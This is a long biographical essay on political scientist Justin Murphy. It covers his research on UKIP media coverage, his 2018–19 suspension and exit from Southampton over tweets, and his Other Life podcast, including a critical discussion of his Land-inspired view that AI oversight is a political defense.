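# Justin Murphy: from politics lecturer at Southampton to independent writer and host of Other Life

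## Academic training and research in political science

Justin Murphy is an American political scientist who held a permanent lectureship in politics at the University of Southampton, in England, and published in established journals. He left academia in 2019 after a suspension over tweets. His career drew notice because he left a secure post in this way and then set out to earn a living from intellectual work outside a university. He has since worked independently under the name Other Life, which covers a podcast, a newsletter and a company.

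### The doctorate and the Southampton post

Murphy received a doctorate in political science from Temple University in Philadelphia in 2014. The thesis, *Mass Media and the Domestic Politics of Economic Globalization* (Murphy 2014), argued that since the 1960s the mass media had weakened democratic control over how countries respond to open trade and capital markets. It consists of three article-length studies. In the first, Murphy argued that the media make welfare spending less responsive to the groups that globalization harms, and found statistical evidence consistent with this. In the second, Murphy proposed that the public's reaction to a country's economic exposure depends on how much of the national media foreigners own, but the evidence was mixed. In the third, Murphy examined why the countries most open to trade are more likely to repress their media, using cross-country statistics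 and a reconstruction of events in Argentina and Mexico.

A permanent lectureship is a British teaching and research post with no contract end date, roughly comparable to an American assistant professorship. Murphy's co-author Daniel Devine, who now holds a post of this rank in the same department, gives his title as "Lecturer (Assistant Professor)". Murphy's later profiles use "professor" in the loose American sense. In Britain the word usually means the most senior rank.

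The start date of Murphy's post at Southampton is less certain. On his profile at Superpeer, a site for selling video consultations, he claims "more than 5 years" as a professor of politics before going independent. Counting back from 2019, that would mean he began teaching in 2014 at the latest. Temple's record gives only the year of his degree, so he may well have started teaching before Temple awarded it. His five-year figure could also include teaching elsewhere.

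The same profile lists articles in *International Studies Quarterly*, the *British Journal of Political Science* and *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a computing journal. The *British Journal* article is a matter of public record, but the other two listings are Murphy's own claims.

### Who gets the blame for open markets

*Mass Media and the Attribution of Blame for Globalization*, a manuscript in Southampton's repository, continues the argument of the thesis. It bears no author's name, but its subject and location make Murphy the likely author, and it may be the article that Murphy lists under *International Studies Quarterly*. It starts from a standard account in political economy that voters who lose from open markets will punish the government, so governments that want open markets buy those voters off with welfare spending. This arrangement fails if the losers blame the world economy instead.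 The author expected the media to shift blame to the world economy, because reporters tend to follow the range of elite opinion, and elites mostly describe globalization as an outside constraint on governments.

The data come from a French survey of 1992–93. Interviewers asked people where they got most of their information, which problems facing France were most important, and who was to blame for them. The analysis uses the second most important problem because so many respondents named unemployment first. It compares people who blamed the government with people who blamed international forces. For a typical respondent, relying mainly on the mass media raised the probability of blaming international forces from 0.33 to 0.41, holding constant the type of problem, including whether it concerned economic openness. Naming a problem of openness, such as foreign competition or the Maastricht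 Treaty on European union, raised the probability more, from 0.41 to 0.68.

The media might also affect blame indirectly, by making people notice openness as a problem, but the evidence for this is thin. Media reliance raised the probability of naming such a problem from 0.08 to 0.11, which adds about one percentage point to the probability of blaming international forces. The evidence linking blame to ratings of the government looks stronger. Respondents who blamed international forces rated the government's handling of the problem at about 2.0 on a four-point scale, against 1.6 for those who blamed the government.

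The author chose France as a hard case. A referendum on Maastricht had just made economic openness a visible political choice, so if the media shifted blame away from government there, they probably did so elsewhere too. This is a reasonable argument for generalizing the finding, but it doesn't address the more basic problem that the survey compares different people at one time. Those who relied on newspapers and television may already have thought differently from those who relied on family and friends. The author controlled for education, class and interest in politics, but had no measure of interest in international affairs. The survey also predates widespread use of the web.

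### Coverage and support for UKIP

Murphy's best-documented paper, *Does Media Coverage Drive Public Support for UKIP*, written with Devine, uses data over time, which make it easier to tell which of two things came first. It examines the UK Independence Party, a right-wing populist party that campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union. Critics complained that UKIP received far more coverage than other parties of its size. The BBC and the broadcasting regulator Ofcom defended its prominence before the 2015 election by pointing to its rising results and poll ratings. Their defence implied that support drives coverage. Research on Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany had suggested that coverage drives support for similar parties, but those countries use proportional representation, which gives small parties more room. Britain was again a hard case for finding this effect, because under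 its first-past-the-post system only the leading candidate in each constituency wins a seat.

Murphy, listed as an assistant professor at Southampton, and Devine, then a postgraduate researcher there, built two monthly series on UKIP's support and media coverage for the 160 months from January 2004 to April 2017. They measured support as the share of respondents who told the pollster Ipsos MORI that they would vote UKIP, and coverage as the number of national newspaper articles that mentioned the party, which totalled 65,416.

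Both series drift over time, and two drifting series can look related when they have nothing to do with each other. So the authors took logarithms and then worked with the change from one month to the next, which is roughly a percentage change. A standard criterion for choosing the number of past months to include pointed to three. With S for support, A for articles and Δ for a monthly change, the model is a pair of equations:

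ΔS(t) = constant + a₁ΔS(t−1) + a₂ΔS(t−2) + a₃ΔS(t−3) + b₁ΔA(t−1) + b₂ΔA(t−2) + b₃ΔA(t−3) + controls + error

ΔA(t) = constant + d₁ΔA(t−1) + d₂ΔA(t−2) + d₃ΔA(t−3) + e₁ΔS(t−1) + e₂ΔS(t−2) + e₃ΔS(t−3) + controls + error

This is a vector autoregression, in which each variable depends on its own past values and those of the other. It controls for a time trend and for months with a general or European election. The model tests each direction of prediction separately. The b terms are not all zero if earlier coverage helps to predict support beyond what earlier support already predicts, and the e terms are not all zero if earlier support does the same for coverage. Economists call this added predictive power "Granger causality", after Clive Granger.

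The b terms were 0.100, 0.083 and 0.085. Only the first is significant at the 5% level on its own, but the joint test gives p = 0.032, meaning a result this strong would occur about three times in a hundred if past coverage did not help predict support. The joint test on the e terms gives p = 0.71, which is no evidence that support predicts coverage.

Murphy and Devine then varied the model, reporting some of the variations in the *Supplementary Information for “Does Media Coverage Drive Public Support for UKIP”*. They added unemployment and public concern about immigration, then UKIP's vote share at the last election, then particular events such as the 2016 referendum. They also replaced mentions of the party with mentions of its leader.

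| Monthly model | Coverage predicts support (p) | Support predicts coverage (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Election months only | 0.032 | 0.71 |
| Plus unemployment and immigration concern | 0.039 | 0.73 |
| UKIP's last vote shares | 0.026 | 0.55 |
| Vote shares replaced by notable events | 0.019 | 0.56 |
| Leader coverage, three versions | 0.022 to 0.084 | 0.36 to 0.48 |

The pattern is consistent, though somewhat weaker for leaders. The effect is small. An extra 52 articles in a month would raise support by an estimated 0.03 percentage points or so, and one of the largest jumps in coverage, 1,847 articles or more, would raise it by about one point.

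That one-point figure is only a rough estimate. It treats 1,847 articles as growth of 35%, which is their share of the highest monthly total in the data (5,212). The model measures growth against the previous month, and by that measure a jump of that size must be at least 55%, so this shortcut lowers the estimate. Starting from UKIP's peak support of 16% raises it, because the same proportional rise from 8% would be worth half as many points.

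### What the test leaves open

Granger causality tests only whether one thing helps predict another. Murphy and Devine concede that a hidden third factor could move newspapers first and voters a month later. They also found strong signs that coverage and support move together within the same month. Monthly data cannot show which moves first in that case, so each may drive the other over days or weeks.

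The null result in the other direction, from support to coverage, also calls for some caution. The first e term is −0.037 with a standard error of 0.17. A true effect of 0.1, the same size as the effect Murphy and Devine found from coverage to support, is well within that margin. The data therefore contain evidence that coverage leads support, but they are too noisy to show that support does not lead coverage. Murphy and Devine cite a 2016 case study of newspapers in which Deacon and Wring concluded that UKIP's political standing made it hard to ignore, and the statistics do not rule that out.

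To address the timing problem, the authors repeated the exercise on 335 weeks of data from 2010 to 2017. Changes in coverage in each of the previous six weeks had a positive and significant association with support, which helps their case. But the text reports no link from past support to coverage, while the printed results include a significant negative one at seven weeks. The table of weekly Granger tests also repeats the monthly figures exactly, with degrees of freedom that do not fit a model with seven lags. This looks like a copying error. It doesn't undermine the weekly coefficients, but readers can't rely on the weekly test as printed.

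Murphy and Devine also looked for past months in which coverage grew while support was flat or falling. Between June and September 2012, monthly articles rose from 123 to 261 with no rise in the polls to explain the increase. Support jumped in October, and monthly articles reached 948 by November. In 2013, coverage rose from 613 articles in July to 1,154 in August, while support fell from 11% in August to 8% by November before recovering. Murphy and Devine acknowledge that they cannot distinguish such changes from random noise. The 2013 episode could also be explained by Britain's plan to lift work restrictions on Romanians and Bulgarians in January 2014, which may have increased both coverage and support as the date approached.

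Counting articles also ignores their tone, so a story calling UKIP racist counts the same as a friendly profile. The authors' impression was that most of the coverage was negative. They suggest, but did not test, that hostile coverage may help a party whose voters distrust the press. This is consistent with what happened in April 2006, when David Cameron, then leader of the Conservatives, called UKIP "fruitcakes, loonies" and "closet racists". The party's support rose slightly and stayed up for three months. The authors advised journalists to discount some of the public interest they see in a party like UKIP, since journalists' own past reporting probably created part of it.

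### The Tea Party, and writing for a wider public

Murphy also studied the populist right in the United States. In *Is the Tea Party Libertarian, Authoritarian, or Something Else?* (Havercroft and Murphy 2018), he and his Southampton colleague Jonathan Havercroft examined why earlier researchers had found both libertarian and authoritarian attitudes among supporters of the conservative protest movement that arose in 2009. They took nine attitudes from the 2012 American National Election Study, a large academic survey, and applied factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together. They wanted to know whether belief in a strong state and moral traditionalism form one dimension, separate from attitudes toward the government. If so, a person can distrust the government and still want the state to uphold traditional morals, which would mostly explain the mixed findings.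 They then used regression to test whether these dimensions, separately or in combination, help explain support for the Tea Party. Like the French study, this one uses data from a single period, so it can describe who supported the movement but provides little evidence of whether the attitudes or the support came first.

Murphy lists *Foreign Affairs* among the popular outlets that carried the work. He also wrote about UKIP for the *New Statesman*, a British political weekly, three weeks before the 2015 general election. Murphy and Devine (2016) posted a version of *Does media coverage drive public support for UKIP* the following April. The study was published in July 2018, according to the UK's national research assessment, and appeared in a 2020 issue of the journal.

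Murphy's claims about Ukip's media coverage became more modest over time. The headline of Murphy (2015), *Ukip don’t deserve their media prominence. Here’s the proof*, claimed far more than a Granger test can show, although editors often write headlines. When the journal article was published, Murphy called the effect "non-trivial" in Gulf Times' *Media coverage of Ukip helped to increase its support*, but denied that coverage was "the main driver of Ukip support by any stretch".

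## The suspension and the departure from Southampton, 2018–2019

The dispute that preceded Murphy's departure from Southampton was about his Twitter posts, not his research. It began on 14 May 2018, when he tweeted that he found it "very difficult to see" how anyone pro-choice on abortion could have "ethical objections to necrophilia". The date comes from the tweet's identification number, which encodes the time of posting. According to Murphy's notes to an episode of the Other Life podcast, the tweet went viral and Katie Way interviewed him about it for Babe.net, a website aimed at young women. The site ran an article on 17 May.

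### The argument in the tweet

Murphy stated his conclusion without his reasoning, but he was probably arguing from consistency. Suppose someone thinks abortion is permissible because a fetus is not a person and so cannot be wronged. A corpse is not a person either, so by the same reasoning it cannot be wronged, and they must either accept necrophilia or reconsider their view of abortion.

The obvious objection to Murphy's comparison is that a corpse used to be a person. People care what happens to their bodies after they die, and others can violate those wishes, whereas a fetus has never had any. Many defences of abortion also rest on a woman's right to decide what happens to her own body, whatever the status of the fetus, and that principle counts against necrophilia because the dead person never agreed to it. The comparison has some force against people who think an act can only be wrong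 if it harms a being that is conscious at the time, but they are a much smaller group than pro-choice people as a whole.

### The complaints

Most public information about the complaints comes from two pieces published in the first week of February 2019. *The silencing of academics* (2019) is a column by Joanna Williams in spiked, a British online magazine that campaigns against restrictions on speech. *Lecturer who likened abortion to necrophilia says free speech is gone* (2019) is a newspaper story that quotes an interview Murphy gave to The Tab, a student news site. The copy cited here is weak evidence because it comes from a blog that reposted the story on 1 February without naming the newspaper. It agrees with Williams's column on the main points, but both pieces may rely on the same interview.

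According to Williams, colleagues accused Murphy of "hateful" comments on Twitter and reported him to the university's managers. Murphy also faced criticism, according to the reposted story, for using the word "retard", which some students considered "ableist" and "hateful". It's unclear whether these students complained formally or only objected in public. Murphy replied in later tweets that there was a difference between ableism and "calling retards retards".

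Neither piece names a complainant or quotes more than a word or two of a complaint, but we can infer the likely case against him. A lecturer teaches and marks students, some of whom will have had abortions or have disabilities. If he publicly likens their choices to necrophilia, or uses a slur for disabled people, they may reasonably doubt that he will treat them fairly. A university that promises its students and staff respect could decide that such comments break that promise, even on a personal account. The case is stronger for the slur than for the abortion tweet, which at least made a claim that others could dispute.

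### The disciplinary process

Williams wrote that managers used "respect" policies to determine that Murphy's comments were "incompatible" with the university's values. She didn't name a policy or quote a rule from one. She also used "respect" to describe the policies in a case at the University of Lincoln, so the word may be her general description rather than a policy's title.

By February 2019 Murphy was facing a hearing for gross misconduct, which in British employment practice means conduct serious enough for an employer to dismiss someone without notice. Employers normally investigate before such a hearing, often suspending the employee on full pay during the investigation. The employee can answer the charge at the hearing, which may end in no action, a warning or dismissal.

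A university spokesperson declined to discuss the case, saying that Southampton does not comment on ongoing investigations of individual staff. The reposted story also attributes the word "incompatible" to the university, so the word probably came from an earlier statement or from correspondence that Murphy had shared.

According to both pieces, the suspension was for 30 days. But the newspaper also reported that Murphy had been on paid leave since his suspension four months earlier, which would mean that it began around the start of October 2018. Neither piece explains the discrepancy. Southampton probably suspended him for an initial 30 days and then kept him on paid leave while it continued to investigate, which fits the spokesperson's reference to an ongoing investigation. It's less plausible that the 30 days were a penalty, since the university would then have punished Murphy before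 the hearing and kept him on paid leave afterward.

If the suspension began in October, it came more than four months after the abortion tweet, and neither piece explains the delay. The summer vacation accounts for much of it. The complaints about the word "retard" may also have come later, and if so, they could have done more to trigger the suspension than the headlines suggest.

British universities sometimes imposed long suspensions. *The Banned List*, compiled by the campaign group Academics for Academic Freedom, includes Thomas Docherty, a professor of English whom the University of Warwick suspended for nine months. According to the group, his offences included sighing and using irony. The list is incomplete, and its entries for 2018 and 2019 do not include Murphy.

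Murphy kept releasing podcast episodes during his leave and opened an account on Patreon, a site where supporters pay creators. He told The Tab that academics had already lost the freedom to speak and that the university's bosses "definitely want to fire me". He said he would rather speak freely and be fired than fight to keep the job. He also said that he did not regret any particular remark and was not trying to be a hero or a martyr.

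He had taken a similar position on Facebook in 2018. He wrote that he would not be a professor if professors could not reveal what they thought and how they lived, talk to "certain kinds of people" or use everyday language. He said that he valued thoughtful criticism but did not care whether anyone, including his employer, merely found him inappropriate. The phrase "certain kinds of people" suggests that Murphy thought the company he kept, perhaps including his podcast guests, was also at issue, though neither account of the complaints mentions this.

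### Whether colleagues should have argued with Murphy

Williams accepted that Murphy's colleagues had every right to challenge his view. She objected that they instead reported him to managers, who then measured the view against a policy. She saw this as an attempt to rid the university of views that some people find distasteful. She argued that academics should show students how to argue against ideas they object to, and that referring those ideas to a disciplinary panel teaches the opposite lesson.

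This is a good reply for the abortion tweet, which any colleague could have answered with a post. It is less convincing for the slur, which Williams did not mention in her column, because an insult contains little to refute. She also stated that colleagues did not challenge Murphy's view, without saying how she knew.

Williams's own comparison with Lincoln complicates the argument further. Andrew Dunn, a senior lecturer there and a member of UKIP, argued that many unemployed people stay on benefits because they are too choosy about jobs. His colleagues responded on Twitter, but by Williams's account their criticism soon became rude. The university held an inquiry, found that everyone involved had breached its "respect" policies, and dismissed Dunn in 2017 after disciplinary action. He claimed unfair dismissal, and the judge ruled that he had "no legal right to defy political correctness"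 under the Equality Act. Dunn's colleagues had at first done what Williams wanted from those at Southampton, yet he was still dismissed. Williams could fairly answer that she did not have insults in mind, but public argument between colleagues can itself become a disciplinary matter.

Williams was writing just after the Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public regulator, had issued guidance with other bodies to make free expression the default on campus. The guidance distinguished freedom of expression from academic freedom, and Williams replied that there is no clear boundary between them. The distinction matters for Murphy because he studied the media and populist parties, not the ethics of abortion. If academic freedom covers only a scholar's own subject, he had only the same freedom to post his tweet as anyone else. On Williams's view, academic freedom protected the tweet as well.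 But she did not want the state to enforce that protection, because she thought official guidance could not change a university's culture and might weaken its independence.

Williams had a personal stake in the wider argument. AFAF records that students at King's College London had tried to stop her from speaking at an event in November 2018.

### How the post ended

Murphy was still waiting for his hearing when Williams's column appeared on 6 February 2019. By 28 August he had left, or at least decided to leave. He released the recorded interview with Way that day, according to My Podcast Data's episode catalogue, *Explorez tous les épisodes de Other Life*, with a note about the tweet's role in his "eventual departure from academia". On 17 September the writer Razib Khan, in *Browncast Episode 67, Conversation with freelance academic Justin Murphy*, introduced him as "until recently" a political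 scientist in Britain and mentioned that he had moved back to the United States.

It is unclear from the press coverage and Murphy's podcast notes whether he resigned, was dismissed or agreed a settlement. The best clue is a talk he gave to Southampton students, *Has Academia Failed?*, with "My Honorable Retirement" in its full title. In the notes he promised to explain how he "made the decision to leave academia for full independence on the internet". This sounds more like a resignation or an agreed exit than a dismissal. But it is Murphy's own description, and the "retirement" is presumably a joke, since he had received his doctorate only five years before. Someone who expects to lose a job can also decide to leave first. His boast that "I pwned this university", internet slang for beating an opponent, appears in the notes without an explanation of what he had won.

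A charge of gross misconduct can end without a dismissal. According to AFAF, the University of Central Lancashire suspended Chris Hill, a mathematics lecturer, in spring 2018 and later charged him with gross misconduct over his criticisms of religious belief. Hill brought a legal challenge and left by "mutual agreement". Murphy may have left on similar terms, but there is no sign that he took legal action, and he had told The Tab that he would rather be fired than fight. The evidence is thin, but he seems most likely to have resigned before the hearing reached a decision.

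Murphy's short descriptions of his career don't mention that the university suspended him and began a case that could have led to his dismissal. On Superpeer, he wrote only that he had been a professor of politics before "going full-time" as a content creator and entrepreneur. Someone who read only that profile would take the move for an ordinary change of career. Elsewhere he has presented it as part of a broader trend he calls "prestige defection", in which people give up positions at prestigious institutions to work independently. The August 2019 note doesn't contradict these descriptions, because he may have wanted to leave and also been under pressure to go.

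### Murphy's criticism of universities

While the case was open, Murphy talked mainly about speech. He told The Tab that academic culture was "unbearably oppressive". His later criticism is broader. In April 2021 he discussed his departure on the podcast Outsider Theory, in an episode titled *The Long March Out of the Institutions with Justin Murphy*. According to the show notes, he thinks political correctness is only one symptom of the "real ailments" of the contemporary university, though the notes don't list the other symptoms.

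Murphy had already named one possible cause in his talk to the Southampton students, where he argued that technological acceleration was "overheating" academia. He had therefore made the broader diagnosis before he established himself elsewhere. But he gave the talk at the time of his departure, after the suspension, so it can't show that he would have left without the disciplinary case.

By 2025 he was also making an economic argument. According to TBPN Digest's *Justin Murphy on independent scholarship, tech-capital acceleration* (2025), an automated summary of an interview, Murphy considers tenured academia a worse "hustle" than working with technology startups, because the competition is brutal and there is no upside. Unlike his complaint about speech, this argument would apply equally to a lecturer with no controversial opinions. But it is a better argument against starting an academic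 career than against staying in one. Murphy had already won the competition for a permanent post, and the main thing he stood to lose by leaving was its security.

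## The podcast and the writing: subjects, guests and views on AI

Murphy started the Other Life podcast in 2017, while he was still a lecturer at Southampton. By May 2026 he had released 244 episodes, or roughly 300 hours of audio, according to the directory Play Podcasts. That averages about one a fortnight, but he released 50 in 2022, his busiest year, eight in 2025 and only two in the first five months of 2026. In a September 2025 episode titled "I Fell Off (It's So Over)", he talked about losing momentum in his projects. As of June 2026, the newest episode in Apple's directory was his interview with the writer Jacob Siegel, from 17 April.

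### Universities, the left and frank speech

One early guest was Russell Bentley, a professor of political theory at Southampton who had been a senior manager there. In his notes for Other Life, Murphy praised Bentley's candour about higher education "from within the belly of the beast". By 2019 he was talking more often to people at odds with institutions or their own political side. In March, just before he left England for good, he asked the writers Nina Power and DC Miller whether anything could save the left from its "current insanity". In August he interviewed Angela Nagle, who had made a left-wing case against open borders.

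In another 2019 episode, Murphy and Xenogothic, a blogger on accelerationism, discussed the ethics of shoplifting from self-checkout machines. Murphy introduced the topic on Other Life as coming "from the rap sheet that nearly got me fired". The complaints at Southampton therefore probably went beyond abortion and disability, and "nearly" fits a resignation or a settlement better than a dismissal. In 2023, the data scientist Mark Ledwich came on the podcast partly to dispute Murphy's position on shoplifting.

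Murphy argued for speaking freely in a London talk, released in October 2019, on parrhesia, an ancient Greek term for telling the truth at some risk to oneself. He claimed that "inappropriate honesty is not merely feasible, increasingly it is a dominant strategy". In game theory, a dominant strategy is one that gives the best result whatever other people do. Honesty can't be one for someone whose employer may punish it, so the claim is more plausible for people whose income doesn't depend on such an employer. Alexander Bard, a former record producer, made that condition explicit on the podcast two months later. By Murphy's summary, Bard advised people to make enough money to walk away from anyone, and to leave any place where they were afraid to speak.

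In November 2019 Murphy interviewed Claire Lehmann, editor of the online magazine Quillette, and told listeners that he would now ask successful independent intellectuals more about how they had succeeded.

### Accelerationism, exit and religion

Murphy was also exploring accelerationism, a more radical body of theory. In July 2018, two months after the abortion tweet, he released a conversation of nearly three hours with Nick Land, a British philosopher living in Shanghai and one of accelerationism's main figures. Other Life's *Ideology, Intelligence, and Capital with Nick Land* (2018) covered artificial intelligence, capitalism, religion and Bitcoin. A day later, J.G. Michael's podcast Parallax Views (2018) published an interview in which Murphy explained accelerationism and its main variants.

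Accelerationism is a family of theories in which capitalism and technology keep speeding each other up. Left accelerationists want to keep the technology and redirect it toward a society after capitalism, a programme that Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams set out in a 2013 manifesto. Right accelerationists want to free capitalism from political restraint, and Michael had put Land in this camp in an earlier episode. Unconditional accelerationists think no political programme, left or right, can steer the process.

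Land objects to left accelerationism because he thinks capitalism already works by destroying its own earlier forms. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he argues that there is no difference between intensifying capitalism and destroying it, and that no revolution from outside could change it as thoroughly as it changes itself. A left accelerationist can reply that the left wants to change private ownership, which capitalism leaves in place while it keeps replacing its products and firms.

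Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023) notes that since the late 2010s most people have associated the word with white supremacists who hope to worsen social conflict through terrorism. That strategy differs from the theories Murphy was discussing.

Two further ideas from the *Parallax Views* interview help explain Murphy's later projects. "Exit" means leaving an institution or a state to build an alternative, instead of trying to reform it from within. "Patchwork" is the world that might result, made up of many small, independent societies that people could choose between. Murphy discussed both in connection with his research on political ideology and fragmentation.

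He also presented religion as a "social technology" against the horrors that modernity can produce, and linked his radical politics to a renewed interest in Catholicism. Here he drew on Theodor Adorno, a German philosopher who criticized instrumental reason, which seeks the most efficient means to an end without asking whether the end is worthwhile. But valuing religion as a technology means valuing it for its effects, which is close to what Adorno was criticizing. If the unconditional variant is right, religion might also protect people who live through the acceleration, but it could not slow it down.

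In February 2019, while he was waiting for his disciplinary hearing, Murphy reposted the interview on his own podcast as *Acceleration, Adorno, JB Peterson, Catholicism* (2019). He credited Michael's questions with helping him make connections he had never made in public. In the notes on Other Life, he wrote that for intellectuals, podcasts are "first and foremost production technologies", meaning that they are more a way to develop ideas than to reach an audience. This may explain why so many of his episodes are loose conversations of an hour or two.

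### *Based Deleuze*

Murphy's main theoretical work from this period is *Based Deleuze* (2019), a short book about the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, published under the Other Life name. "Based" is internet slang for holding unpopular opinions without caring who approves. The book's thesis, summarized in its subtitle, *The Reactionary Leftism of Gilles Deleuze*, is that Deleuze belonged to the left but his thought also has a reactionary side.

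Deleuze matters to accelerationists because of *Anti-Oedipus*, his 1972 book with Félix Guattari. They asked whether the revolutionary path might be to push the movement of the market further instead of withdrawing from it. But the book also gives good reason to doubt Murphy's label. Deleuze and Guattari thought that capitalism dissolves old ties such as family, religion and nation, then revives them artificially to keep order. They favored the dissolution and associated the revival with fascism, whereas reactionaries usually want the old ties back. The milder claim that Deleuze fits poorly with today's academic left could still be true.

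Murphy also taught a six-lecture course on the book. The fourth lecture, which he released as a podcast in April 2020, was about Deleuze's essay on "societies of control". Deleuze argued there that power was moving from closed institutions, such as schools and prisons, to continuous monitoring. The reading list also included Michel Foucault's lectures on truth-telling, a study of Diogenes the Cynic and Murphy's own talk on parrhesia, or frank speech. Murphy apparently saw such speech as a way to resist this kind of power.

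He launched the paperback in Los Angeles in February 2020 at the podcast's first live show. The guest was Curtis Yarvin, the programmer who founded the Urbit computing project and a prominent opponent of democracy. Yarvin spoke about benevolent dictatorship, "sovereign corporations", America's need for an Augustus, and his rejection of Nazis and white nationalism. Murphy still disagreed with conservatives on some points. On Outsider Theory in 2021, he discussed what they get wrong about critical theory, the tradition to which Adorno belonged.

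### Crypto, then the lives of writers

From mid-2020 the podcast increasingly covered earning a living online. In a November 2020 episode of Other Life, Anirudh Pai of Superpeer argued that education would merge with the influencer economy. He cited China, where people with specialist knowledge were already making a living from paid groups and livestreams. Pai had a commercial interest in this forecast, since Superpeer's business was paid video calls. Murphy advertised the episode with a line from Land, "Neo-China arrives from the future", which he analysed at length five years later.

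The next month Bradley Miles, whose startup Roll helped creators issue their own cryptocurrencies, came on the podcast. Murphy conceded that the boom in new coins around 2017 had attracted many scammers, but he thought established communities were now creating real value with their own tokens. He pointed out that many of these tokens traded for good prices. This is weak evidence, because buyers in 2017 also paid high prices in the hope of selling for more.

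In 2022 his guests included Urbit engineers and Joey Krug, an investment chief at the crypto fund Pantera Capital. Chartable, another podcast directory, lists a September episode with David Fuller, who co-founded the media company Rebel Wisdom. Fuller argued that "heterodoxy" had exhausted itself now that the peak of "wokeness" had passed. If he was right, Murphy's podcast needed other subjects, because it was built on defying political correctness.

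In 2023 Murphy drew lessons from the lives of independent writers. In May he presented Samuel Johnson, the eighteenth-century critic, as proof that perseverance and self-reliance can overcome a lack of outside support. In July he used William Burroughs's life to show the importance of small, private groups of friends. In the August episode on the poet Ezra Pound, he admired Pound's generosity and eye for talent but treated his descent into fascism as a warning about resentment, which Murphy called a trap for people who rebel against institutions.

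As advice, these biographies have a selection problem that Murphy would know from political science. Equally stubborn writers whom nobody remembers don't have biographies, so the famous cases can't show how often stubbornness leads to success. Even the famous writers had mixed results. Burroughs lived for years on an allowance from his parents, and John Kennedy Toole, the subject of another 2023 episode, died before anyone published *A Confederacy of Dunces*.

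Philosophy became more prominent again in 2024. In November Murphy defended Christianity against Friedrich Nietzsche, who had dismissed Christian belief as naive and slavish. Murphy replied that Christ asks people in the Gospel of John to pursue the truth, not to believe blindly. This answers the charge of naivety better than the charge of slavishness, which for Nietzsche was mainly about where Christian morality came from. Two episodes on Plato followed, and then Murphy returned to Land.

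### Reading "Meltdown" one sentence at a time

Land's 1994 essay "Meltdown" is about technology and markets escaping human control. Murphy called it "the most underrated work of social theory from the 1990s" on Other Life, and argued that in its roughly 3,500 words Land foresaw developments from cryptocurrency to the Covid pandemic. Murphy's series on the essay covers it one sentence at a time. He had reached the sixth sentence by October 2022, with Other Life's *Deregulation and the State Arms-Race Into Cyberspace* (2022). In May 2025 he went back to the third and then covered the seventh and eighth, and he reached the ninth in October.

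Murphy made his clearest statement about AI policy in the Other Life episode of 9 May 2025. Land had written that as markets "learn to manufacture intelligence", politics becomes more modern and more paranoid, and tries to take control. Murphy argued that "manufacture intelligence" is more than a figure of speech. He relied on the economists Ludwig von Mises, who argued that planners without market prices cannot work out the best use of resources, and Friedrich Hayek, who added that prices collect knowledge that no single person has. If a tin mine closes, for example, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why. The market has in effect solved a problem that none of them could have solved alone. Murphy traced this process back to the first stock markets, around 1600.

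The second half of the sentence concerns the political reaction. Murphy read much of modern politics, including Soviet collectivization, as an attempt to control forces that it cannot control. Land's earlier essay "Machinic Desire" had described "Politically Organized Defensive Systems", whose core rule is that "the outside must pass by way of the inside", meaning that a political order admits new forces only through channels it controls. Murphy applied this to AI and concluded that calls for AI safety and centralized oversight are a political defense against a new form of intelligence.

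### Whether the argument counts against oversight

A supporter of oversight could accept much of this description. States do want to vet powerful technologies, as they already do with aircraft and medicines. But a regulator protecting its own power can still be right that something is dangerous. Murphy's account may explain why people ask for oversight, but to prove them wrong he would need to show that the danger is small or that oversight cannot work.

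Hayek gives him some support on the second point. A central office will never know everything that thousands of developers and users know, so it will make mistakes. But Soviet collectivization is a poor comparison, because it abolished private farming, while safety rules normally keep the market and set conditions on what companies may sell. Prices also leave out harms to people who are neither buyers nor sellers, unless the law makes someone pay for those harms. The most serious risks from AI would fall largely on such people, so Hayek's argument is weakest for the risks that most justify oversight.

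Murphy's reading also depends on AI being an outside force. Land thought it was, because he regarded capital as an artificial intelligence alien to humanity. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a journal article on Land's concept of capital, credits him with tracking real trends in capitalism but finds contradictions in his philosophy that give good reason to doubt that capital has broken free of human beings. A critic in Spike Art Magazine, whose objection is more political, agrees that Land's picture of runaway technology describes the present well but argues that large companies use the "fantasy of technological inevitability" as cover for a class war. If that is right, oversight constrains particular companies whose owners and managers make choices, and it is not paranoid to want it.

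In his next episode, which was less about policy, Murphy took Land's phrase "soft engineering" to mean that the human body has become something to program. Other Life connected this idea with the pandemic, the film *Ex Machina* and AI girlfriends.

### Why China

In an October 2025 episode of Other Life, Murphy explained the theory behind "Neo-China arrives from the future", a line from Land's "Meltdown". Land had called the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence space". In Murphy's account, capital is a self-improving intelligence that uses humanity as a "temporary host or bootloader". Human instincts and morals resist it, so it has to manipulate people into building it. Murphy compared this to the Terminator films, which Land cites. He said Land treats the idea almost as a scientific postulate that one can assume to see which predictions follow.

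Land predicted that this future would arrive first in China, because Western moral concerns would hold the process back elsewhere. His evidence in 1994 was the special economic zones, areas such as Shenzhen where China had suspended many of its normal economic rules. Murphy thinks events have vindicated Land. By Murphy's figures, Shenzhen's output rose about 800-fold in real terms between 1980 and 2024, and its income per person rose about 14-fold. He also noted that China added 277 gigawatts of solar power in 2024, more than the United States had ever installed.

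These numbers are impressive, but they don't establish as much as Murphy suggests. His two Shenzhen figures imply that the population grew more than fifty-fold, so most of the 800-fold rise came from people moving there. He also showed a chart on which Chinese GDP barely rises before 1994 and bends sharply upward around 2005, and inferred that Land saw the boom before almost anyone. But steady percentage growth looks flat at first and steep later on this type of chart. China's economy was already growing by about 13% a year in 1994, and "Meltdown" mentions a "Sino-Pacific boom". Land deserves some credit for expecting the boom to last and for predicting "neo-mercantilist panic reactions" in the West, which Murphy sees in Donald Trump's tariffs. However, Land's claim is about an artificial intelligence, and none of Murphy's figures concern AI.

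Murphy's account of Western "moral drag" is weaker still. He suggested that Chinese culture places less value on individual human life because it lacks the West's Christian background, while admitting that China is not his field. He offered no evidence for this, and his own forecast counts against it. Unlike Land, he expects China to liberalize and democratize in the long run as it grows richer, and then to face the same problems as the West. If he is right, China's advantage comes largely from its stage of development rather than a lasting difference in culture.

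Murphy said this forecast follows from everything political scientists know about all countries, but this overstates how much they agree. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi argued in 1997 that wealth helps existing democracies survive but does little to create new ones. On their view, China could become rich without becoming democratic.

### The Siegel interview

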